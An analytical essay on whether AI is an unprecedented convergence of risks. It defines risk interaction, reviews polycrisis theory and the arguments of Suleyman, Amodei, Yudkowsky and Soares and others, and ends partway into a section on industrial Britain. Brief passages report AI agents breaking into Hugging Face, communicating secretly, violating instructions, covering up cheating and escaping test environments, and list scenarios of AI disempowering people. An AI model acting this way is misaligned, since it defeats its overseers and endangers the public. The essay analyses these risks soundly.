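# Historical precedents for converging technological risks, and whether AI is without precedent

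## What it means for technological risks to converge

Technologies developed separately sometimes make one another more dangerous. In the late 1940s, only aircraft could deliver an atomic bomb, and the flight took hours, which left the crew time to turn back. Germany had already fired long-range V-2 rockets at London, Antwerp and other cities in 1944 and 1945. They carried ordinary explosives and killed thousands of people, but did not change the course of the war. Around the end of the 1950s, engineers put nuclear warheads on intercontinental missiles. This created a risk that neither the bomb nor the rocket had posed alone, because a government might now have half an hour between launch and impact, and nobody could call the weapon back.

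Such a pairing is a convergence of risks. Steam engines and crowded industrial towns may be another. Many writers now think that artificial intelligence (AI) combines several dangerous trends at once, in a way that has no precedent. We can use history to assess that claim only if our definition of convergence is strict enough to rule some cases out, because a writer who tries hard enough can connect almost any two developments of the same decade.

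A trend is a development that can be described and measured separately, such as the falling price of coal, the rising speed of missiles, or the growing capability of AI models. "Modernisation" is too broad to count as a trend because it includes all the others. Risks converge when two or more trends act on one another so that together they cause more harm than the sum of what each would cause alone. The interaction is the harm in excess of that sum.

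### Putting a number on the interaction

Let H stand for harm added to a baseline. H(A) is what trend A adds when B is absent, H(B) is what B adds when A is absent, and H(A,B) is what the two add together. The interaction is then

I = H(A,B) − H(A) − H(B)

Suppose a town has 10 accidents a year that cost 1 unit each, for a yearly bill of 10. Trend A doubles the number of accidents, which raises the bill to 20, so H(A) is 10. Trend B instead doubles the cost of each accident, which also raises the bill to 20, so H(B) is 10. If both trends reach the town, it has 20 accidents at 2 units each, for a bill of 40, so H(A,B) is 30. That is 10 more than H(A) and H(B) combined, because the extra cost per accident from B also applies to the extra accidents from A. Planners who foresaw each trend perfectly but added the two effects separately would budget 30 for a bill of 40.

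More generally, if A multiplies the number of accidents by a and B multiplies their cost by b, the interaction comes to 10(a − 1)(b − 1). Its share of the added harm rises as the trends grow:

| Growth of each trend | Harm the two add together | Interaction | Interaction as a share of added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 2.1 | 0.1 | 5% |
| Twofold | 30 | 10 | 33% |
| Threefold | 80 | 40 | 50% |
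| Tenfold | 990 | 810 | 82% |

Adding up separate forecasts works well enough early in the trends, but later it underestimates their combined effect. A third trend makes the error larger. If C doubles the number of people hurt in each accident, and the cost with it, the three doublings together raise the total cost from 10 to 80. The trends acting separately account for only 30 of that 70 increase.

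The interaction, I, can also be negative, because harms can overlap as well as compound. If either of two poisons in a well would kill the same ten villagers, both together kill ten, not twenty, so I is minus ten.

The fourfold rise in the town counts as an interaction on an additive scale but not on a ratio scale, where two doublings should produce a fourfold rise. Epidemiologists have long argued about which scale to use. The additive scale seems right for this purpose, because people bear harm as injuries and losses, which add up.

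The harder problem is that nobody observes H(A) or H(B). Britain had steam engines and fast-growing towns at the same time, so we can't observe how much harm it would have suffered with only one of them. A historian can compare places where one trend came early and the other late, or can trace the mechanism step by step. Both methods can go wrong, because a war or a run of bad harvests may have raised the harm in the years when both trends were present. An estimate of I therefore needs support from a documented chain of causes.

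### Coincidence, side effects and shared techniques

Two misfortunes in the same year are a coincidence until there is evidence that one changed the damage the other did. In 2020, Kenya had its worst locust invasion in 70 years while Covid-19 was spreading. The swarms had begun to build up in 2019, independently of the virus, but the pandemic delayed supplies of pesticide and equipment, which made the swarms harder to control. The link was response capacity, a society's ability to notice a harm, agree on a remedy and carry it out. Neither event was a technological trend, but the case shows that risks which coincide by chance can still converge if one adds to the damage the other does.

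A single technology with many bad effects also falls outside the definition. Cars kill pedestrians, pollute the air and divide neighbourhoods. These harms may be very large, but they all come from one trend, which has no other trend to interact with.

The word "convergence" also has an older meaning in economics, which is easy to confuse with this one. Rosenberg (1963), in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, wrote of "technological convergence" between industries whose products had little in common. *Understanding the Bicycle as a Product* (Mari, 2021) retells how it began in American arms workshops, which spent decades and a good deal of government money learning to machine parts so alike that any part would fit any gun. From the 1850s, sewing machine makers adopted the method and hired some of the workers. Bicycle makers learned the method from them, and car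 makers learned it from bicycle makers.

Rifles and sewing machines were very different products, but the manufacturers of both had to cut, drill and grind metal to close tolerances. Machine-tool firms solved a problem for one industry and then sold the solution to the next. Rosenberg noticed that the earliest bicycles in both England and the United States came out of sewing-machine plants. Albert Pope built his first "Columbia" in 1878 in a corner of the Weed Sewing Machine Company's works at Hartford. Turret lathes that toolmakers had developed for bicycle wheel hubs later shaped crankpins for locomotives.

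Later scholars have broadened the term. *AI-Enhanced Multi-Dimensional Measurement of Technological Convergence through Heterogeneous Graph and Semantic Learning* (2025) credits Rosenberg with introducing it, but uses it for any integration of previously distinct technologies, bodies of knowledge and markets. Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned*, applied the original idea to information technology. He found that it works quite well where the main customers are technologists, but fails in commercial markets, where most of the value has arisen, because technical advances there are distinct from commercial ones and know-how flows less freely between firms.

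Techniques can converge without their risks converging, as when bicycle makers adopted methods from sewing machine manufacturing. Risks can also converge while the techniques remain separate, as with the physics of the atomic bomb and the engineering of the rocket. Rosenberg's history is still a useful warning that two trends that look separate to outsiders may have a common technical origin.

### Pervasive technologies and tight links

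That warning applies most strongly to what economists call general-purpose technologies. Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described them in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, with the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors as examples. Many industries use such a technology as an input, and it has a lot of room for improvement. It also makes research more productive in the industries that adopt it, an effect Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call innovational complementarity. For example, a better chip makes it worth designing a better engine controller.

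A technology like this can speed up many trends at once, including harmful ones, which makes convergence more likely. It also makes the trends harder to count. If cheap computing improves both missile guidance and early-warning radar, those could be two trends with a common cause or one trend with two effects. No rule settles this cleanly, but a workable test is whether each development was already under way before the shared technology affected it. Rockets flew before engineers had digital computers to guide them, so missile flight counts as a separate trend even though computers later improved it.

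The harm that interacting risks cause depends partly on how much time people have to respond. The American sociologist Charles Perrow studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and drew a general theory from it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He looked at two properties of a system. The first was complexity, which meant that parts affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. The second was tight coupling, which meant that links are so direct and fast that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if one lecture is cancelled, the others go on. A chemical plant or a reactor is tightly coupled, with little slack, steps that must follow a fixed order, and few substitutes for a part that fails. Perrow argued that serious accidents should be expected in a system with both properties, however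 careful the staff.

Coupling is separate from the interaction between trends and adds to its effect. Two trends may compound each other over decades, leaving time for inspections, laws and repairs, but tight coupling removes that time. Missiles had this effect on nuclear strategy, and would have shortened the time to think even if the number and power of the warheads had stayed the same.

### The polycrisis model and its critics

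Perrow mostly studied single plants or industries. Researchers at the Cascade Institute in Canada have attempted a similar analysis of the whole world under the name "polycrisis", which refers to causally entangled crises in several systems that do more harm together than they would separately. Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined the word in the 1990s, and the economic historian Adam Tooze popularized it in 2022. The philosopher Adam Bales has since built a polycrisis model for AI, but the Cascade work deals mainly with war, pandemics, food, energy, finance and climate.

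*Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis* (Lawrence, Shipman and Homer-Dixon, 2024) explains each crisis as a combination of slow stresses and fast trigger events. Stresses, such as rising inequality and climate heating, wear down a system's resilience over years or decades. Trigger events, such as an assassination, a large bankruptcy or a devastating storm, take anything from seconds to weeks and are usually local and hard to predict. A systemic crisis begins when a trigger combines with a stress and knocks the system out of its normal range of behaviour, with major harm to people. The system is like a ball in a bowl. Stress makes the bowl shallower, until a knock that used to make the ball wobble sends it over the rim. In the 2008 financial crisis, entangled bank balance sheets were among the stresses and the collapse of Lehman Brothers was the trigger.

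This is an extreme case of the formula. If neither the stress nor the trigger would have caused a crisis alone, H(A) and H(B) are both zero and all the harm comes from the interaction. That seems too simple for technological risks, many of which do steady damage without a trigger. The Cascade researchers acknowledge this gap, giving slavery as an example of immense suffering that came from a stable system and that their model does not class as a crisis. A convergence of risks can also be gradual, as in a town whose inhabitants are poisoned a little more each year.

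Crises in different systems connect along three causal pathways. They may share a common stress, such as an ageing population that puts more demands on hospitals and shrinks the workforce. One crisis may set off another in a domino effect, as when heavy government spending to get through Covid-19 helped to trigger inflation. Or two crises may feed back on each other, as when a pandemic overwhelms hospitals, which makes the pandemic worse. In their guide, Lawrence and colleagues divide these links into four types: between stresses, from a stress to another system's trigger, from a crisis to another system's stress or trigger, and between two crises.

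A common stress is weak evidence of convergence. It explains why two crises arrive together, but if neither then affects the other, the total harm is only the sum of their separate harms. Domino effects and feedback are better evidence, because one crisis changes what happens in the other. Feedback can also be benign, as when a stock-market crash brings down communication networks and this might slow herd selling.

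The Cascade researchers identify two earlier polycrises in the past half-century, though they grant that some people may not consider them truly global. In the 1970s, oil shocks combined with stagflation, the mixture of high inflation and low growth. In 2008–09, the financial crisis combined with tight oil supplies and long-standing strains on food production, and bankruptcies, food-price rises and unrest followed in many countries. The researchers still call the present polycrisis unprecedented, on two grounds.

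The first argument is that the world has become more connected. Air freight grew sixfold between 1980 and 2020, and internet use went from almost nothing to 60 per cent of the world's population. The value of world trade in goods rose twelvefold between 1980 and 2022, though part of that rise is inflation because the figure is in current prices. As markets joined up, they also became more alike, with the same financial instruments, crop strains and operating systems in use on several continents. A system that is both densely connected and uniform can fail all at once, much as one disease can destroy a whole field of a single crop. This is a strong argument that shocks can spread by more routes than they could in the 1970s, but the difference is one of degree, since the oil shocks of that decade also depended on a connected world.

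The other ground is that human activity is pushing the Earth's physical and ecological systems far from their earlier balance. The planet now takes in about 1.36 watts per square metre more heat than it gives off, according to the estimate the group used in 2024. The novelty is harder to dispute here, but the figure measures only the size of one stress, not how much that stress multiplies the harm from war, disease or debt.

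Critics have attacked the whole idea. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2023, the historian Niall Ferguson called the polycrisis an "illusion" and said people were just living through "history happening". Gideon Rachman of the *Financial Times* asked whether the term meant anything more than a lot of bad things happening at once that can affect one another. Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and Janzwood replied to both men a few weeks later in a newspaper article, *Earth’s Polycrisis Is No Mere Illusion*. They wrote that today's crises are more numerous and varied than those of the 1970s, and together do far more harm than they would in isolation. They argued that the underlying risks are getting worse at a faster rate and increasingly coming to a head at the same time, and that extrapolating from the past no longer works.

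Ferguson's two remarks conflict, because linked crises cannot be an illusion if they are a normal part of history. The plague of the fourteenth century was one such crisis. It moved quickly along trade routes across Eurasia and reached people already weakened by famine and a worsening climate. This example counts against Ferguson's "illusion", but also against the reply by Homer-Dixon and colleagues that our species has never faced this kind of situation before.

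Rachman's version is harder to answer because he already concedes that one thing can affect another. The dispute is over the size of that effect, I, which the reply asserts is large without estimating it. Its evidence is a list of disease outbreaks since 2002 and a set of warming rates. These show separate risks worsening, though the list may partly reflect better detection. The link between them, that a warmer world makes outbreaks more likely, appears mostly as a forecast. The Cascade researchers themselves say that current knowledge of the mechanisms linking global risks is shallow. So far they have made a good case that the interactions exist, but a much weaker one that they are larger than ever before.

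### Three conditions for a historical case

A past episode counts here as a convergence of technological risks if it meets three conditions:

1. The trends had separate origins. Each had a history of its own before they met.
2. Historians can trace a causal link between the trends, step by step.
3. The joint harm was greater than the sum of the harms that the trends would have done alone.

Requiring the trends to have separate origins excludes a single technology with many side effects, such as the car. The trends can still become linked later, as they did in the interesting cases.

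Evidence for the causal link has to come from engineering records, documents or data, not from an impression that things went wrong together. Such impressions are unstable. The World Economic Forum surveys experts every year on the worst global risks and draws diagrams of how they connect. As Lawrence and colleagues point out, the diagrams show static correlations between risks that people perceive as related, and only four of the top ten risks in the 2023 report were still in the top ten a year later. The risks themselves had probably not changed that much.

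A promising case is most likely to fail on the condition of joint harm. The link between Pope's bicycles and Weed's sewing machines can be traced to the corner of a particular factory, but the case fails because no harm came of it. Where there was harm, the historian does not need the exact value of I, only good reason to think it is above zero. The best reason is that the danger disappears when either trend is missing. An example is the danger of a nuclear attack with only half an hour's warning. Without the warhead, a single missile could not destroy a city, and without the missile, the bomber crew would still have had time to turn back.

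## The claim that AI has no precedent, premise by premise

People who call AI unprecedented usually do so in a sentence, or in a list of differences from some older technology, and they do not all mean the same thing. The claim is easier to test if we lay it out as an argument:

1. Several trends in AI that affect its risks are rising at once.
2. These trends reinforce one another.
3. No past technology combined such trends in this way or to this degree.
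4. Where there is no precedent, the record of how people coped with past technologies is a poor guide.

If all four premises hold, having survived steam, electricity and the atomic bomb gives us little reason to expect that we will cope with AI. This argument is a reconstruction, since no author sets out the whole of it in this form and most assert only two or three of the premises.

Together, the first two premises describe AI as a convergence of risks. Premise 3 adds that the convergence is new, and premise 4 is that this novelty is a reason to distrust history. Several writers accept that the convergence is new but reject premise 4.

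### Three meanings of "no precedent"

In the loosest sense, AI has no precedent because no past technology was identical to it, but this is true of everything. The bicycle had no identical predecessor, yet sewing machine makers knew how to build one. If this kind of novelty were enough for premise 4, history would never be a guide to anything.

A stricter claim is that AI has no precedent in kind, meaning that no past case had the same sort of combination and the same mechanism. An AI system that makes its own plans might be an example. Governments have usually controlled dangerous machines by controlling their owners, which could fail if the owner no longer controls the machine. Novelty in kind therefore supports premise 4, at least for remedies that relied on what has changed.

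AI might instead have no precedent in degree, meaning that it resembles earlier technologies but exceeds them all in speed, breadth or severity. This supports premise 4 only if the difference is large enough to make a remedy fail. A legislature that needs three years to pass a law can keep up with a danger that takes thirty years to grow, even if the last such danger took sixty, but it will be too late if the danger grows in one year. Nuclear missiles crossed such a threshold when they took away the hours in which a government could have recalled its bombers.

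### Which trends are rising together

The best-known version of the first two premises comes from *The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, and the writer Michael Bhaskar. The book describes an "emerging cluster of related technologies centered on AI and synthetic biology" that will bring "unprecedented risks". Synthetic biology means designing new organisms or redesigning existing ones. It grew out of genetics and laboratory work, largely apart from AI, so the two fields meet the condition that converging trends must have separate origins. Brad Worley, a US Air Force captain, explains the link between them in Air University's review of the book. Genetic equipment has become cheap enough for hobbyists to run biology labs, and AI could help them attempt far more radical changes to genomes.

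In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, traces a similar link in more detail. He observes that mass killing takes both motive and ability. Someone who can make and release a plague is probably a highly trained virologist with a good career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may have the motive but lacks the skill. Advances in molecular biology have already made the materials easier to get, though the work still takes great expertise. Amodei fears that AI will give the loner that expertise.

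If Amodei is right, most of the extra harm would come from the interaction between cheap materials and expert advice, since a non-expert can do little with either alone. The historical evidence is thin because this has not happened. His examples include the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with sarin gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and the anthrax letters of 2001. He points out that none of these attackers used a contagious agent, because they could not make or obtain one.

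His essay also contains a longer list of dangers, which fits premise 1 less well than it seems to. He asks what a national security adviser should fear if a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", some 50 million of them, appeared in about 2027. He gives five dangers: the AI might pursue hostile aims of its own, terrorists might use it to cause destruction, a dictator or company might use it to seize power, it might cause mass unemployment, and the pace of change might destabilise society. All five follow from one trend, the growing capability of AI, so like the harms of the car they are not a convergence.

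The same goes for the feedback loop that worries Amodei most. AI already writes much of Anthropic's code, which speeds up work on the next model, and he thinks a generation of AI might build its successor on its own within a year or two. Such a loop would accelerate one trend, AI progress, but it would count as an interaction in the sense of premise 2 only if that faster progress made a separate danger worse.

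*How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, comes closer to stating how this could happen. It argues that many unprecedented challenges could emerge at around the same time, because rapid automation makes each of them more likely and harder to handle. It gives two mechanisms. First, AI systems that already do crucial jobs in the economy would be better placed to gather the resources needed to disempower people. Second, automated research could produce new weapons faster than anyone could build protections against them, which would make every malicious user more dangerous. In both cases, one development changes the damage that another can do, as premise 2 requires. Both are forecasts, though, and the 80,000 Hours piece adds that AI could help someone make a bioweapon even without broad automation.

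In *The Thought*, the journalist Claire Berlinski applies the idea to the whole age, writing of "a system of grave, correlated hazards unlike any our species has previously confronted". Her list goes well beyond AI and includes rivalry between nuclear-armed powers, the collapse of alliances that held back the spread of nuclear weapons, and dangerous work in biotechnology. Her description almost summarizes the first three premises, but "correlated" is a weak word, since hazards can be correlated just by sharing a cause.

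### New in kind, or only in degree

Suleyman and Bhaskar list four "unique characteristics" of the coming wave. Asymmetry means that a few people can do disproportionate harm. Hyper-evolution is very fast improvement, omni-use is usefulness for almost any purpose, and autonomy is the ability to act without a person directing each step. In their account, all four make the technology harder to contain, which means to monitor, limit and, if necessary, shut down.

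Three of the features look like differences of degree. Electricity was useful for a great many purposes, computers improved very fast, and small groups of people have long been able to do disproportionate harm. Autonomy is the best candidate for a difference in kind, since no steam engine ever chose its own next task. The book's own scheme also suggests a difference of degree. As Worley recounts, Suleyman counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies, from fire to the internet, and treats the present wave as the 25th and most disruptive. Worley himself thinks that Suleyman and Bhaskar overstate the threat and neglect the possibility that people will adapt gradually. (The book's most quotable line on novelty, which begins "Never before have we witnessed technologies with such transformative potential", is not in Suleyman's voice at all. It comes from a passage presented as an AI's answer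 to a question.)

Recent events have made autonomy less hypothetical. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal essay by longtime critics of environmental predictions of catastrophe, acknowledges that the agents communicated secretly, violated instructions and covered up cheating, but sees little evidence that they acted of their own volition. That may be right, but even without volition the agents differ in kind from a badly made boiler, because they chose a harmful course that nobody had ordered.

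Many claims of novelty compare AI with only one technology, usually the atomic bomb. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, published such a comparison in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They list ten things the two have in common, including catastrophic risks, arms races and both peaceful and violent uses. Then they list ten that apply to "only AI":

| What differs | Klyman and Piliero's entries for "only AI" |
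|---|---|
| The technology | It is general purpose, can resemble human intelligence, is becoming much cheaper, has advantages that don't plateau, and gains strength from other emerging technologies |
| The industry | It is decentralised, the private sector leads it, and its products are often openly available |
| The record so far | It is not highly regulated and has not yet caused mass deaths |

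"Only" here means only AI of the two technologies being compared. Steam engines were also general-purpose machines that became cheaper and came mostly from private firms. The atomic bomb had caused no mass deaths before August 1945 either, so their absence is a matter of timing.

Of the ten entries, the one about other emerging technologies matters most for convergence and is the most doubtful. Nuclear weapons also gained strength from emerging technologies, when engineers put warheads on rockets, and Klyman and Piliero don't explain why AI should count as different in this respect. They make a better case elsewhere in the article, where they discuss how to limit each technology. A country can run a power reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so inspectors have a threshold to monitor. AI has no such threshold, because a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help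 a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that AI far more intelligent than people would probably kill everyone, hold most firmly that AI differs in kind from its precedents. *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, opens with "Yes". They too compare AI with nuclear weapons, and the ten differences they list fall into three groups.

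Some of the contrasts drawn between AI and nuclear weapons concern the technology itself. Nuclear weapons are not smarter than humanity, do not copy or improve themselves, and do not make plans. Engineers can also calculate the force of a bomb before they build it. Other contrasts concern scale. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, a laboratory that builds one bomb cannot deploy 100,000 copies a week later, and no investors are paying for stockpiles to grow tenfold every year. The remaining contrasts concern how people view the danger. Physicists agree that bombs kill, and governments treat nuclear war as a real and unacceptable possibility.

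The contrasts about people describe their capacity to respond, which could change without any change in the technology. The contrasts about the machine would be differences in kind, but they mostly describe a superintelligence that does not yet exist. Several of these properties have precedents outside nuclear physics when taken one at a time. A virus copies itself and mutates, and an army makes plans. But there is no precedent for one thing that does all of this and is also smarter than the people trying to stop it. On that reading, Yudkowsky and Soares do have a combination without precedent, as premise 3 requires, but it consists of properties in one machine, while the first two premises are about separate trends.

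The historian Niall Ferguson, who dismissed the polycrisis as an illusion in 2023, has since claimed that AI differs in kind from earlier inventions. He writes in *Elon's Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong* (Ferguson, 2026) that no earlier invention, from fire to the internet, could have replaced people entirely. Two months earlier, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026), he had discussed a possible precedent, the fall in the number of horses on American farms from about 20 million in the 1910s to 1.6 million in 1974, after engines took over their work. So machines have replaced a whole class of workers before. The comparison is imperfect because horses didn't own the engines or have a say in how people used them.

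In *Against historic normalization*, Adam Tooze (2026) makes the clearest claim that the combination itself is new. He suggests that we may be in "a new mash-up the likes of which we have simply never seen before", and his example is the mixture of a world-threatening technology with private greed and risky finance. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was a government programme, and he cites a colleague's remark that closing it down would not have crashed the stock market, whereas stopping the AI boom might. Each ingredient is familiar, so the argument doesn't require AI itself to have any new property, only evidence that the ingredients affect one another. Tooze has a plausible mechanism for this, since investors who depend on continued growth have a reason to resist a pause.

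Other writers rest their case mainly on speed. 80,000 Hours compares AI with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which took thousands and hundreds of years respectively, but expects AI to transform the world in decades or less. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares AI with nuclear weapons and the industrial revolution, and thinks it could change the economy "far faster than previous technologies have". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a normal technology, dispute even the claim about speed, while William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect a very large acceleration.

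### Whether the past is a poor guide

*The end of history as a guide*, an opinion article in the Indian business newspaper Mint, states premise 4 outright: "The past is fast losing its reliability as a guide to the future". Brianna Rosen, an Oxford researcher who used to work at the White House National Security Council, made a similar case to journalists before an AI summit in Dublin. According to Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before* (2026), she argued that the printing press, the Industrial Revolution and the internet are poor guides because AI differs in speed, scale, persistence, economic impact and accountability. The reporter warns that such comparisons give a "false sense of security" because they make it seem that we already know how to deal with a big technological change.

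Speed, scale and economic impact are matters of degree, so Rosen needs to show that they are large enough to make the usual remedies fail. Her remarks about governments support her case better than that list does. She said that officials can see little of the most advanced systems, including models that companies have not released, and that governments are short of technical staff. Regulators need to see a product to use the methods that worked on boilers or aircraft. The obvious remedy, though, is to give them access and hire more engineers.

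Amodei supports the argument from speed with numbers. In four years, he writes, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Congress can take several years to pass a law. If both figures hold, the technology a law describes may no longer exist by the time the law takes effect. He also says that AI will probably bring challenges "that we have no prior experience in handling".

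Yet Amodei bases his remedies on past experience. He thinks the best comparison for now is with cars, aircraft and drugs, and wants a regulator modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block models that fail its safety tests. He adds that governments may later have to treat the most powerful systems more like weapons-grade nuclear material. This position is consistent if AI differs from the older technologies only in degree, so that each precedent is useful up to a certain level of danger or speed and a different one is needed beyond it.

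Yudkowsky and Soares have a stronger reason for premise 4, because it concerns how people came to cope with earlier risks. When a nuclear power plant explodes, engineers elsewhere study the accident and do better next time. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity gets only one attempt with superintelligence. If so, a long record of learning from disasters offers no comfort, because a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. They write that analogies apply "only in narrow ways" and that no established playbook exists. Their argument depends on whether the first serious failure would also be the last. Smaller accidents with weaker systems may come first, as the Hugging Face break-in did, and engineers can study those. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably answer that lessons from weak systems may not carry over to much stronger ones.

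In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (2026), the historian Timothy Garton Ash is pessimistic for a different reason. He expects survivable disasters, and puts the chance of some disaster above 90 per cent, but fears that even an AI equivalent of Hiroshima would not unite humankind enough to control the danger. Klyman and Piliero regard nuclear governance as a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and can only hope that governments will regulate AI without such a shock. Garton Ash's doubt that a shock would work again is another argument against relying on the record. He bases this doubt on traits already visible in people and AI, and cites agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that recently broke out of their test environments.

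Tooze criticizes how people choose their comparisons. They tend to pick episodes that ended tolerably, such as the Cold War, and the outcome comforts them even when nobody mentions it. They talk about the Manhattan Project more than about Hiroshima. This doesn't mean that history has nothing to teach.

 A biased choice of cases is a reason to add the grim ones.

Several writers who stress novelty use history in this way. Suleyman's pessimism about containment rests largely on past failures, such as the Ottoman Empire's attempt to restrict the printing press. His argument therefore assumes that the past is a useful guide to AI. Klyman and Piliero write that AI is in many critical respects "not analogous to anything we have seen before", but they borrow ideas from agreements on naval incidents, outer space and biological weapons. They see no contradiction because they compare each precedent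 with only one feature of AI.

Ferguson combines novelty with precedent in another way. In a June paper, he compares the races between AI companies and between the United States and China with the narcotics and nuclear races of around 1960, and argues for arms control. In September, Ferguson (2026) warns in *AIpocalypse Now* that AI will bring the next 9/11, the next global financial crisis, the next pandemic and perhaps the next world war. Although the cause may be new, all these kinds of harm have happened before, and much of what people know about coping with them applies whatever the cause. For example, a hospital can isolate infected patients whether or not software helped to design the virus.

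The essay adds less on the size of the danger. Ferguson asked five chatbots for the probability that AI will kill everyone within a decade, and concluded that their answers ran from below 10 per cent to above 50. Four of them gave their own estimates, all about 10 per cent or less. The fifth, Gemini, declined to give one, and its figure above 50 described the views of the most worried researchers.

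The *Breakthrough Journal* writers reject premise 4 more directly. In their experience, new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and useful remedies are more readily available. They claim no special knowledge of AI, and they say "usually", which allows for exceptions. Their rule is a sensible starting point, but evidence of a new mechanism could overturn it.

The positions compare as follows:

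| Author | Do the trends reinforce one another? | Reading of "no precedent" | Is the past a poor guide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman and Bhaskar | Yes, AI and synthetic biology | Mostly degree, with autonomy in kind | No, past failures of containment are evidence |
| Klyman and Piliero | Asserted in one entry | In kind, compared with nuclear weapons | Only if one relies on a single analogy |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Not argued, beyond self-improvement | In kind | Yes |
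| Amodei | Yes, most clearly for AI and biology | Degree | Partly, because laws are slow |
| 80,000 Hours | Yes, through rapid automation | Mostly degree | No, past revolutions show a pattern |
| Rosen | Not argued | Mostly degree | Yes |
| Tooze | Implied for technology and finance | A new combination | Yes, when the analogy is comforting |
| Ferguson | Not argued | In kind, with familiar harms | No |

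The writers who most firmly reject the past as a guide say the least about trends reinforcing one another. Yudkowsky and Soares don't need the first two premises, since a machine that outwits everyone would be a new problem even if nothing else were changing. Amodei and 80,000 Hours describe the interactions in the most detail, and they still use precedents. To get from convergence to premise 4, someone would have to show that the interaction itself makes a previously effective remedy fail, for example by making a harm grow faster than a government can respond.

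## Steam, coal and crowded cities in industrial Britain

Between about 1700 and 1850, British engineers and mine owners began using steam engines, coal and iron on a huge scale, while millions of people came to live in towns with few sewers and little clean water. Historians agree that these towns were dangerous but disagree about how much of the danger came from industry. The answer determines whether this was a convergence of risks or a coincidence.

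### How engines, coal and iron fed one another

British miners dug coal long before the steam engine, but water flooded the deeper pits. In 1712, the ironmonger Thomas Newcomen installed an engine near Dudley, in the English Midlands, that could pump water out of a mine. It burned so much fuel that it was worth running mainly at a pithead, where the owner had coal too poor to sell. With the water gone, miners could dig deeper and bring up more coal.

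James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769. It needed far less coal for the same work, so mill owners away from the coalfields could afford one. In the 1780s, engineers adapted it to turn a wheel, so cotton mills no longer had to stand beside fast rivers. Owners could build them in towns, close to workers and merchants.

Ironmakers had traditionally smelted ore with charcoal, so the supply of wood limited how much iron they could make. In 1709, Abraham Darby began using coke, which is coal baked to drive off impurities. Later ironmasters used steam engines to blow air into their furnaces, and some of the iron went into more engines. Watt could not get a cylinder round enough to hold steam until the ironmaster John Wilkinson adapted his method of boring cannon to engine cylinders. Rosenberg found the same kind of borrowing between gunmakers and sewing machine makers.

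The Stockton and Darlington Railway opened in 1825, chiefly to carry coal from the Durham pits to a river port, and ran steam locomotives on iron rails. Steel rails, which lasted much longer, came into wide use later in the century. Railways made coal cheaper to transport, which brought it more customers, and each new line added to the demand for iron, engines and fuel.

By then it is better to treat steam, coal and iron as a single trend, coal-fired industry, since none could have grown so far without the others. The loop between them explains why output rose so fast, but the harm from that rise depended on a second trend, the growth of towns.

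English towns were already growing before steam power mattered much. The historian Simon Szreter, in *Health, Economy, State and Society in Modern Britain*, puts the urban share of England's population at 13.4 per cent in 1700 and 24 per cent in 1800, while the average for the rest of Europe stayed below 10 per cent. He credits productive farms, which could feed large towns before the country had factories. *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* (Davenport, 2020) also counts smaller places as towns, and by that definition more than half the people of England and Wales lived in towns by 1851.

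### Output rose faster than wages

Higher pay might have helped families eat better and move out of the worst streets. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) compared the most widely used estimates of output and pay in Britain. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker grew by 46 per cent, but the real wage (pay adjusted for the cost of living) grew by only 12 per cent. Allen named this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in an 1845 book. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker grew by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent.

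Allen explains both periods with a model in which investment comes out of the income of property owners. New machines raised the demand for capital, so the owners of capital took most of the gains. The rate of profit rose from near 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent in the middle of the nineteenth. Owners reinvested their profits until the country had enough capital to make full use of the new technology, and from then on wages rose along with output.

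Other economists dispute this account. Gregory Clark estimates that wages grew faster and output more slowly than in Allen's figures, which would make workers the main winners. Allen finds neither estimate convincing. Nicholas Crafts, who helped produce the output estimates Allen used, agrees that output per worker grew faster than the amount wages could buy, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little.

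The two findings can both be true because workers don't buy the same things they make. If bread becomes more expensive relative to cloth, a weaver's pay can keep pace with the value of the cloth she makes and still buy no more bread. Bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, all made food more expensive in this period.

Whoever is right, the pause in wages is not evidence that risks converged. In Allen's model, it results from technical change and the need for capital, so it is a side effect of one trend. But it helps explain why so many families could not afford to escape bad conditions and had to depend on local government.

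### Why the towns were slow to act

In *Economic Growth, Disruption, Deprivation, Disease, and Death* (1997), Szreter described how rapid growth can damage health. Growth disrupts the arrangements through which people look after one another, leaving some people deprived and therefore more likely to fall ill and die.

In Britain, the disruption affected the parishes first. Since the sixteenth century, parishes had kept registers of their people and, under the Poor Laws, taxed property to support those in need. Szreter credits this system with making the English the first nation to stop dying of famine. But it depended on officials knowing who lived in the parish, and by the early nineteenth century, newcomers had overwhelmed the registers in most towns. Many of the poor also avoided the authorities, who might send them back to the villages they came from.

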